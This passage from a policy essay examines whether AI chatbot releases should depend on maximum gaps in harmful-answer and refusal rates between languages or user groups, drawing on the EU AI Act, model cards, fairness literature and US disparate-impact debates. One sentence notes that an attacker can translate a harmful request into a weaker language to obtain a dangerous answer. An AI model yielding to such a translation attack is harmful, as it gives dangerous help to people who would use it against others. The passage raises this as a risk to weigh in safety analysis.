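The EU AI Act sets more detailed measurement requirements than any of the US rules. It applies mainly to *high-risk* systems, which include those intended for hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 10 requires their providers to examine training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to describe, where appropriate, how the system performs for the specific people or groups it is meant for. The technical documentation must also state how accurate the system is for those groups.

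Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. The provider chooses the outcome to measure, the numerical threshold and the burden of proof. A provider could therefore satisfy the wording by limiting overall errors without limiting the gap between groups.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to move the start to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

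A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fall under the high-risk rules merely because some people ask it about jobs or loans. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They require developers to document how they looked for biases in their data, but not refusal or harmful-answer rates for different groups of users.

### What developers publish before release

When developers release a model, they usually report the main safety results for all users together. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, covers harmful and harmless requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages: Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. The two main tables give one pooled rate for all seven languages, with a margin of error. They include no maximum gap between languages and no breakdown by users' age, gender or dialect. Pooling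 can hide differences between languages like those in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6.

Pooled rates only loosely limit how high the rate in one language can be. If each of the seven languages had an equal share of the prompts, the overall refusal rate of 0.34% on the consumer site could reflect a rate of 2.4% in one language and none in the other six. Under the same assumption, the rate of harmful answers in one language could be as high as 3.3% on the consumer site and 37% through the developer interface. These are extreme cases, and nothing in the card suggests that the failures are so concentrated. But a reader can't use the pooled figures to check whether refusal rates differ between languages by more than a threshold of, say, 1 percentage point. The published margins don't apply to individual languages either, because a language with a seventh of the prompts would have a margin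 about 2.6 times as wide.

The card also reports averages for its tests of general ability in other languages, with 94.0% across 42 languages on one test and 93.0% across 11 on another. The first average would still be 94.0% if 40 languages scored 95% and the other two scored 74%.

Anthropic does publish a paired comparison of political requests, which comes closer to a test of different users. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asks for the same kind of help from opposing points of view, and another Claude model judges whether the two answers are similar in depth and quality. Fable 5.1 treated 98.3% of pairs even-handedly through the developer interface. Anthropic (2026), in a summary on its Transparency Hub, gives 97.9% for the smaller Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 86.2% for Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1's score leaves about 23 uneven pairs but doesn't show which side got the worse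 answers, so it can't establish a gap between left-wing and right-wing users. There might be no gap if the worse answers were split equally between the two sides.

Most comparisons in these reports are between a new model and an older one. Anthropic's September 22 card for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the model's results on election questions as slightly lower than its predecessor's but within the margin of error. The Transparency Hub reports the same for Claude Haiku 5.5, which refused one of 300 legitimate election questions (0.33%), while the older Haiku 4.5 refused none. Accepting a worse result because it could be due to chance applies the optimist's burden of proof. One refusal in 300 is also compatible with a true rate of about 1.6%. A developer using the pessimist's test would have to state how large a decline it could tolerate and then show that the real decline was smaller.

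Anthropic does attach consequences to thresholds for other risks. It has defined two levels of ability to help with chemical and biological weapons, and it chooses a model's safeguards partly by whether the model reaches them. The thresholds describe abilities, such as being able to replace rare expert talent, and experts weigh many tests to decide whether a model meets them.

Other large developers have published partial breakdowns. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 gives knowledge test scores for individual languages, including Swahili and Yoruba, but breaks down its main results on harmful requests by type of harm. Google's November 2025 model card for Gemini 3 Pro reports safety across languages as a single figure, the change from the previous model. A model could improve on that figure while the gap between its best and worst languages grew. Both cards predate the companies'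 current models.

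## Should release depend on a disparity threshold?

The argument for making release depend on a limit has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A developer owes every group of users adequate protection, however good the average is.
2. Developers tend to excuse gaps they find just before release, unless they fixed a limit beforehand.
3. Developers can measure gaps well enough before release to apply a limit.
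4. A developer should therefore hold a model back until it meets the limit.

### Testing the premises

Nearly everyone agrees that every group deserves adequate protection, which supports a minimum standard for each group rather than a maximum gap between groups. If a harmful-answer rate of 3% is good enough for Swahili speakers, it is good enough whether English speakers get 3% or 0.1%. Himmelreich and colleagues base their two tests on this idea that everyone should have enough, even if some have more. Justifying a maximum gap requires the further premise that inequality is wrong even when everyone has enough.

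*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) somewhat supports that premise. It draws on legal scholars who argue that unequal treatment can stigmatize people and express less concern for them, as well as harm them materially. If a chatbot gave harmful answers 30 times as often in Swahili as in English, Swahili speakers might reasonably conclude that the company cared less about them, even if such answers were rare.

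The evidence that developers excuse gaps they find late is indirect. Fan and Wang (2026) argue in *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* that without a rule, some teams retrain a model over a gap that is mostly noise, while others dismiss a real gap. But companies do sometimes act on gaps that come to light late, at least when outsiders publish them. According to Barocas and colleagues, *Gender Shades* got the companies behind the three programs to address the gaps, and one of them later stopped developing face-analysis systems. Those products were already on sale, however. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, a US nonprofit, argues for prevention on its page *AI Civil Rights Act*, on the grounds that people often don't know AI has harmed them until it is too late.

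Fixing a limit in advance also achieves little if the developer can quietly change it. A published limit, or one that an outsider enforces, would be harder to waive.

Whether developers can measure gaps well enough depends mostly on the number of groups. At about 425 prompts per group, the chatbot team could test its 24 groups with 10,200 prompts. Himmelreich and colleagues count 2,592 groups in a European example that combines nationality, ethnic background, gender and three yes-or-no attributes. Testing all of them the same way would take about 1.1 million prompts. Barocas and colleagues think conclusive evaluations are most feasible for a small number of especially important groups, and that most well-known evaluations are better understood as exploratory. A disparity limit is therefore workable for a short list of groups but not for every group that might matter.

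Fan and Wang also object to using the size of a gap as the trigger. Their method uses the observed gap, the probability that the true gap exceeds a threshold, the width of the confidence interval, and the number of relevant cases in the group. It then recommends fixing the model, collecting more data, monitoring, or doing nothing. In simulations, the method reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19.2% compared with acting on the observed gap alone, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed problems. For the older women writing in Hindi, the sensible recommendation would be to collect more data, but the team would still need a rule for whether to release the model in the meantime.

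Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if delaying release does more good than harm and the threshold is the right kind.

### Two models and three rules

Suppose a developer tests two finished models on harmful requests. Model A gives harmful answers to 1% of requests in English and 4% in Swahili. Model B gives harmful answers to 4% in both languages.

Under a parity rule, the developer would choose B, because its gap is zero and A's is 3 points. Under a floor that allows at most 3% in each language, it could release neither. Yet no user would be worse off with A than with B. Swahili speakers would be equally protected by both, and English speakers would get a quarter as many harmful answers from A as from B.

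This comparison assumes that the harm falls on the person asking, as it might with a question about self-harm. If the danger is instead that someone will use the answer to attack others, A's advantage is much smaller. An attacker who knows about the weakness can translate the request into Swahili, so the risk depends on the highest rate in any language.

Choosing B would be *levelling down*, which means reaching equality by making some people worse off without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of an imaginary program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can reclassify as high-risk some of the Black patients whose predictions are least certain. This finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms, which at some point become unacceptable. If a gap still remains, the developer can close it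 only by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, so that the program misses more of their cancers too.

Few developers would deliberately make results worse for one group to close a gap, but fairness software can do this. These tools usually search for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing decisions in uncertain cases reduces accuracy only slightly, so the tools tend to change them in both groups, which helps one group and harms the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. They also cite a study of image recognition in which, for every group, most fairness methods reduced the share of real cases found. These losses don't appear in reports that give only the gap between groups.

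A release threshold could have the same effect through selection. If a team trains 20 versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the smallest gap, that version's gap may be small only because it performs worse in English.

The best reply is that levelling down can force an improvement. Faced with a lawsuit to stop it from extending marriage to same-sex couples, Benton County, Oregon, stopped issuing marriage licenses to anyone until the courts decided whether the state's marriage law was valid. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe this as a temporary measure that supported equality, and suggest that developers could similarly hold back a model that serves a disadvantaged group badly. English speakers are a large market, so a developer that can't sell to them has a strong reason to fix the Swahili version. But this reasoning supports delaying A, not releasing B, because putting B on sale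 would remove the pressure to improve.

Levelling down can also be justified when something is scarce. Removing an unfair advantage in university admissions frees places for other applicants. Safe answers aren't scarce in this way, because giving an English speaker a harmful answer doesn't protect anyone who writes in Swahili.

### When fairness measures conflict

A rule that demands equality on several measures may be impossible to satisfy. In 2016, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan and, separately, Chouldechova proved results of this kind for risk scores. Chouldechova's version follows from an identity that also applies to a moderation filter:

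false-positive rate = s/(1 − s) × (1 − v)/v × catch rate

Here s is the share of a group's requests that are harmful, v is the share of flags that are correct, and the catch rate is the share of harmful requests the filter flags. If s differs between two groups, the other three quantities can't all be equal across the groups unless the filter makes no false flags. The table shows a filter with equal error rates for two groups, P and Q.

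| | Group P | Group Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful requests | 100 of 1,000 | 200 of 1,000 |
| Harmful requests flagged | 90 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Harmless requests flagged | 45 of 900 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 90 of 135 (67%) | 180 of 220 (82%) |

To raise group P's last figure to 82% while still catching as many harmful requests, the filter would have to flag only 2.2% of P's harmless requests, which would make the false-positive rates unequal. The same conflict between measures is how ProPublica and Northpointe could reach opposite conclusions about COMPAS from the same data. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a paper on hiring software, describes a similar tension between equal selection rates and equal error rates.

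The problem is less serious for a chatbot than it looks. A model can have equal over-refusal rates and equal harmful-answer rates across groups even if the groups send different mixes of requests, because each rate is measured on only one kind of request. The team should choose the error rates that match the harms it cares about and accept that other measures will differ.

If a model understands Hindi less well than English, making it more cautious in Hindi reduces harmful answers but adds needless refusals, and making it less cautious does the reverse. It may be impossible to close the gaps with English on both measures until the model's Hindi improves, except by making its English performance worse.

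### When groups ask different questions

Corbett-Davies and colleagues raise a different objection, that unequal error rates can arise even when a system applies the same standard to everyone. Suppose a model accurately estimates the chance that each request is harmful and refuses those above 50%. In one group, 100 of 1,000 requests have a 60% chance of being harmful and the rest have a 1% chance. In another group of 1,000 requests, 200 have a 60% chance and the rest have a 1% chance. The model will refuse 4.3% of the first group's harmless requests and 9.2% of the second's, only because the second group makes more borderline requests. To equalize these rates, it would have to answer requests from one group that it would refuse from the other.

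*Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term infra-marginality for the view that gaps are fair if they come from legitimate differences between groups or in task difficulty.

A team that tests before release chooses the questions, so it can use the same ones for every group and rule out differences in topic as the cause of a gap. The model's risk estimates may also differ between groups without good reason. For example, it may rate a harmless Hindi question as borderline only because it was trained on too little Hindi to distinguish the question from a harmful one. Its risk estimates in Hindi could be accurate on average but much less informative than those in English. Better training data would reduce the gap.

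### How developers might respond to a limit

A developer could close a gap between languages by withdrawing support for the weaker language instead of improving it. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe a parallel in *Palmer v Thompson* (1971). Jackson, Mississippi, had closed its public swimming pools rather than integrate them, and the US Supreme Court allowed the closure because everyone had lost access equally.

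A rule can discourage developers from withdrawing a language to meet the threshold by counting the withdrawal as a refusal rate of 100%. For this to work, the rule has to cover needless refusals as well as harmful answers. A chatbot that answers nothing in Swahili gives no harmful answers in Swahili, so withdrawal would look like a perfect result if the rule covered only harmful answers.

*AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (Luan, Singh and Dai, 2026) analyzes a similar response mathematically. In its model, a company decides how accurate to make a medical program for two groups of patients, and accuracy costs more for the disadvantaged group. A doctor is liable for following the program's wrong advice about a disadvantaged patient if the program is less accurate for that group. As liability rises from a low level, the doctor uses the program less for these patients. At higher levels,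 the company invests in improving the program for them, and its use recovers. If AI developers behave similarly, a weak penalty might lead them to withdraw a model from the disadvantaged group, while a stronger one might lead them to improve it for that group.

But Luan and colleagues also find that requiring equal accuracy can hurt both groups. In their model, the company often lowers accuracy substantially for the advantaged group and raises it only modestly for the other. Doctors who earn money each time they use the program may then use it in unsuitable cases. These results are theoretical and depend on the model's assumptions.

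Delaying a release can hurt the people the rule is meant to protect. Suppose the developer's previous model gave harmful answers to 2% of requests in English and 5% in Swahili. Model A is better in both languages, but a 3% floor would block it and leave Swahili speakers with the previous model. Justice Clarence Thomas made a comparable claim in a court opinion about housing, writing that fear of discrimination lawsuits had led agencies to reject six of eight affordable housing projects in Houston over two years.

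Supporters of a limit can reply that the drawbacks of delay depend on how long the repair takes. Fixing a phrase that the model misreads might take days, while teaching it a language properly might take months. If a developer knows the limit a year ahead, it can collect the Swahili data before the model is finished. The case for waiting is stronger when the previous model is safer, or when there is no previous model and an error could do irreversible harm.

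A release rule may also reward developers for knowing less about disparities between groups, as the optimist's test does. Himmelreich and colleagues add that no measure should show greater fairness just because a developer dropped its data on group identity. Applying the pessimist's test to a fixed list of groups solves both problems, because missing data then count against release.

### Who chooses the groups?

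Any list of groups leaves some people out. Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, reviewed 73 studies of fairness in medical AI. Ninety percent used demographic groups, most often sex (67%) and race or ethnicity (64%), while only 19% used socioeconomic groups, such as people with a certain kind of insurance. They then interviewed 28 patients, clinicians and developers about three programs at Stanford's hospitals. In these interviews, they identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by socioeconomic circumstances or medical condition.

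The size of a measured gap also depends on definitions. Mahamadou and colleagues cite a review that found 14 ways of classifying race in 60 papers, and another study in which small changes in definition could double the measured gap. The relevant groups also vary by country. A list written in the United States might leave out caste, which matters in South Asia, or the urban-rural divide, which matters in parts of Africa.

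Critics of disparate-impact law, which restricts practices that disadvantage a group even unintentionally, see this discretion as a reason to abandon the law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, announced in August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims. The FTC's *Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* argues that almost every policy affects groups differently, so enforcers can choose which groups to favor. It also argues that the only reliable way to avoid a claim is to balance outcomes by race, which the FTC considers discrimination in itself.

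Civil-rights groups want to strengthen disparate-impact law instead. In its July 2026 *Civil Rights Letter to House Democratic AI Commission*, the Leadership Conference asks Congress to require bias testing and write disparate-impact liability into statute. Bains (2026) responds to the charge of racial balancing in *When Machines Discriminate*, written for the same coalition, by pointing out that a gap alone doesn't decide a case. If the defendant proves that the practice is necessary, the claim succeeds only if another practice would serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect.

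The FTC answers that the necessity defense often gives little protection in practice. Whether or not that is true of the courts, the criticism applies more strongly to a fixed disparity threshold, which allows no such defense. A developer that exceeded the maximum gap would fail even if it could justify the gap and had no better alternative.

For a chatbot, the closest equivalent to balancing by race would be applying looser safety rules to users who seem to belong to a certain group. Adding Hindi training data or correcting a misread phrase is different because it helps the model apply the same rules more accurately.

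The FTC also proposed a statement in July 2026 on AI companies that suppress accurate answers. It would treat companies that steer answers away from what users want or reasonably expect as likely to be deceiving them, and complying with a state law might not be a defense. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) and eight other organizations asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They object that it cites no case of a user being deceived in this way, and that many people wouldn't call a system accurate if it worked less well for them because of their skin color. If the FTC adopted the proposal, a company that made its English answers worse to match its Swahili ones would seem to face more legal risk than one that improved its Swahili answers.

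Developers have mostly avoided naming a maximum gap, and the main release reports described earlier contain none. Barocas and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, write that evaluations by group can help a team decide whether a system is ready for release. According to Fan and Wang, a 2023 paper on LinkedIn's practice argues that nobody can specify in the abstract which gaps require action, because the answer depends on the product and its users.

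The political objection is not a reason to avoid using groups, because a release decision based on the average weights each group by its share of the test, which favors the majority. A developer can make its choice of groups easier to challenge by publishing the list and its reasons before testing, and by asking people in each country what is missing from the list.

### Equality, priority and sufficiency

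The choice of rule reflects a disagreement about what makes an unequal outcome bad. *Egalitarians* object to inequality. *Prioritarians* think that helping people matters more the worse off they are. *Sufficientarians* think what matters is whether everyone has enough.

These principles lead to different conclusions about a third model. Suppose model C gives harmful answers to 3% of requests in each language, and 5% of all harmful requests are in Swahili.

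| Model | English | Swahili | Harmful answers per million harmful requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1% | 4% | 11,500 |
| B | 4% | 4% | 40,000 |
| C | 3% | 3% | 30,000 |

If only equality matters, B and C are equally good and both are better than A. Mittelstadt and colleagues note that few philosophers hold this view. Most egalitarians also care about how well off people are, so they could say that B is better than A in one respect but worse overall.

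A rule based only on the worst-off group would select C, because C's highest rate is 3%. It would rank A and B equally unless it broke ties by the next worst-off group. Prioritarians who give extra but limited weight to the worse off would have to compare the number of harmful answers each group receives. Choosing C over A would give Swahili speakers 500 fewer harmful answers and English speakers 19,000 more. Each harmful answer in Swahili would have to count 38 times as much as one in English to justify that choice.

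With a 3% floor, only C is acceptable. With a 5% floor, all three are, and sufficiency gives no reason to prefer A to B. Using a floor therefore requires a second rule for choosing among the models that pass. Someone also has to set the floor, and a small change to it can reverse the release decision.

A *sufficiency* rule can still allow levelling down, depending on its wording. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) warns against requiring an equal share of each group to be above the minimum. If 90% of English speakers and 70% of Swahili speakers had adequate service, a developer could satisfy that rule by reducing the first figure to 70%. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) instead starts from equality and adds a baseline for each group, so that nobody can reach equality by pushing the better-off group below its baseline.

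*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) notes that minimax, the usual rule for the worst-off group, treats inaccuracy as the only harm. A chatbot could do well under this rule while refusing one group far too often.

If the developer can use different models for different languages, it doesn't have to choose between A and C. Using A for English and C for Swahili would produce 11,000 harmful answers per million, fewer than any single model would, and neither group would be worse off than with A. Before accepting a trade-off between groups, a developer should check whether it exists only because one model is being released for everybody.

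### Alternatives to a maximum gap

The table applies four other rules to model A, assuming again that the previous model's rates were 2% in English and 5% in Swahili.

| Rule | Result for model A | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At most 3% in every language | Blocked | Swahili speakers keep a worse model |
| No group worse off than with the previous model | Released | The existing gap can last forever |
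| Release by language, with a 3% floor | Released in English only | Swahili speakers may wait indefinitely |
| Publication with a duty to explain | Released, with the gap explained | Someone has to act on the information |

Mittelstadt and colleagues favor floors, which they call minimum rate constraints. They tested one on a program that predicts who has a high income and gives positive decisions to fewer women than men. A standard equality method raised the rate for women and lowered it for men. A minimum rate raised the rate for women by the same amount without changing decisions for men. They showed this only on the data used to fit the program, and they acknowledge that levelling up usually reduces overall accuracy more than a standard method does for the same degree of equality.

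A rule against worsening protects groups from paying for improvements elsewhere. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) states it as a condition on every group *a*:

risk for group *a* with the new model ≤ risk for group *a* with the baseline model

A rule that no group may do worse than it did under the previous model would block almost every release if it were applied to observed rates. If the old and new models both had a true refusal rate of 5% in all 24 groups, and the team tested each model on a separate set of 40 prompts per group, the new model would look worse in nine or ten groups by chance. The rule needs a margin for error, but small real declines within that margin could then add up over several releases. Comparing each model with a fixed older one as well as with its predecessor would prevent this buildup.

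Releasing a model language by language spares English speakers from waiting for a fix in Swahili. This works less well for other attributes, since a developer can hardly release a chatbot to men first and women later. It is also difficult to enforce, because people will write in Swahili whether or not the developer lists it as a supported language. Keeping the older model available for Swahili is better than blocking the language, if the developer sets a date for replacing that model.

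A duty to explain could follow the structure of the court procedure that Bains describes. The developer would publish each group's rate with its margin of error, justify any gap above a stated size, and report which alternatives it had tried. Asking for reasons can expose an unjustified practice. In *Griggs v Duke Power* (1971), a power company required a high school diploma and aptitude tests that disproportionately excluded Black workers. It lost because the evidence showed no relationship between these requirements and job performance. New York City's experience with hiring audits suggests that publication alone is weaker, so an outsider should be able to reject an inadequate explanation.

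Combining these rules would avoid most of the problems of a maximum gap. A developer could set a floor for serious harms and make an exception only when the new model improves on the old one for every group that misses the floor and makes no other group worse off. The developer would also have to explain any large gap and set a deadline for meeting the floor. It could release model A, which is safer than its predecessor in both languages, but would have to explain the gap to Swahili speakers and tell them when the model will meet the floor. It could not release model B, which would double the harmful-answer rate in English. If there were no previous model to compare with, the exception wouldn't apply, and the developer could release A only in English.
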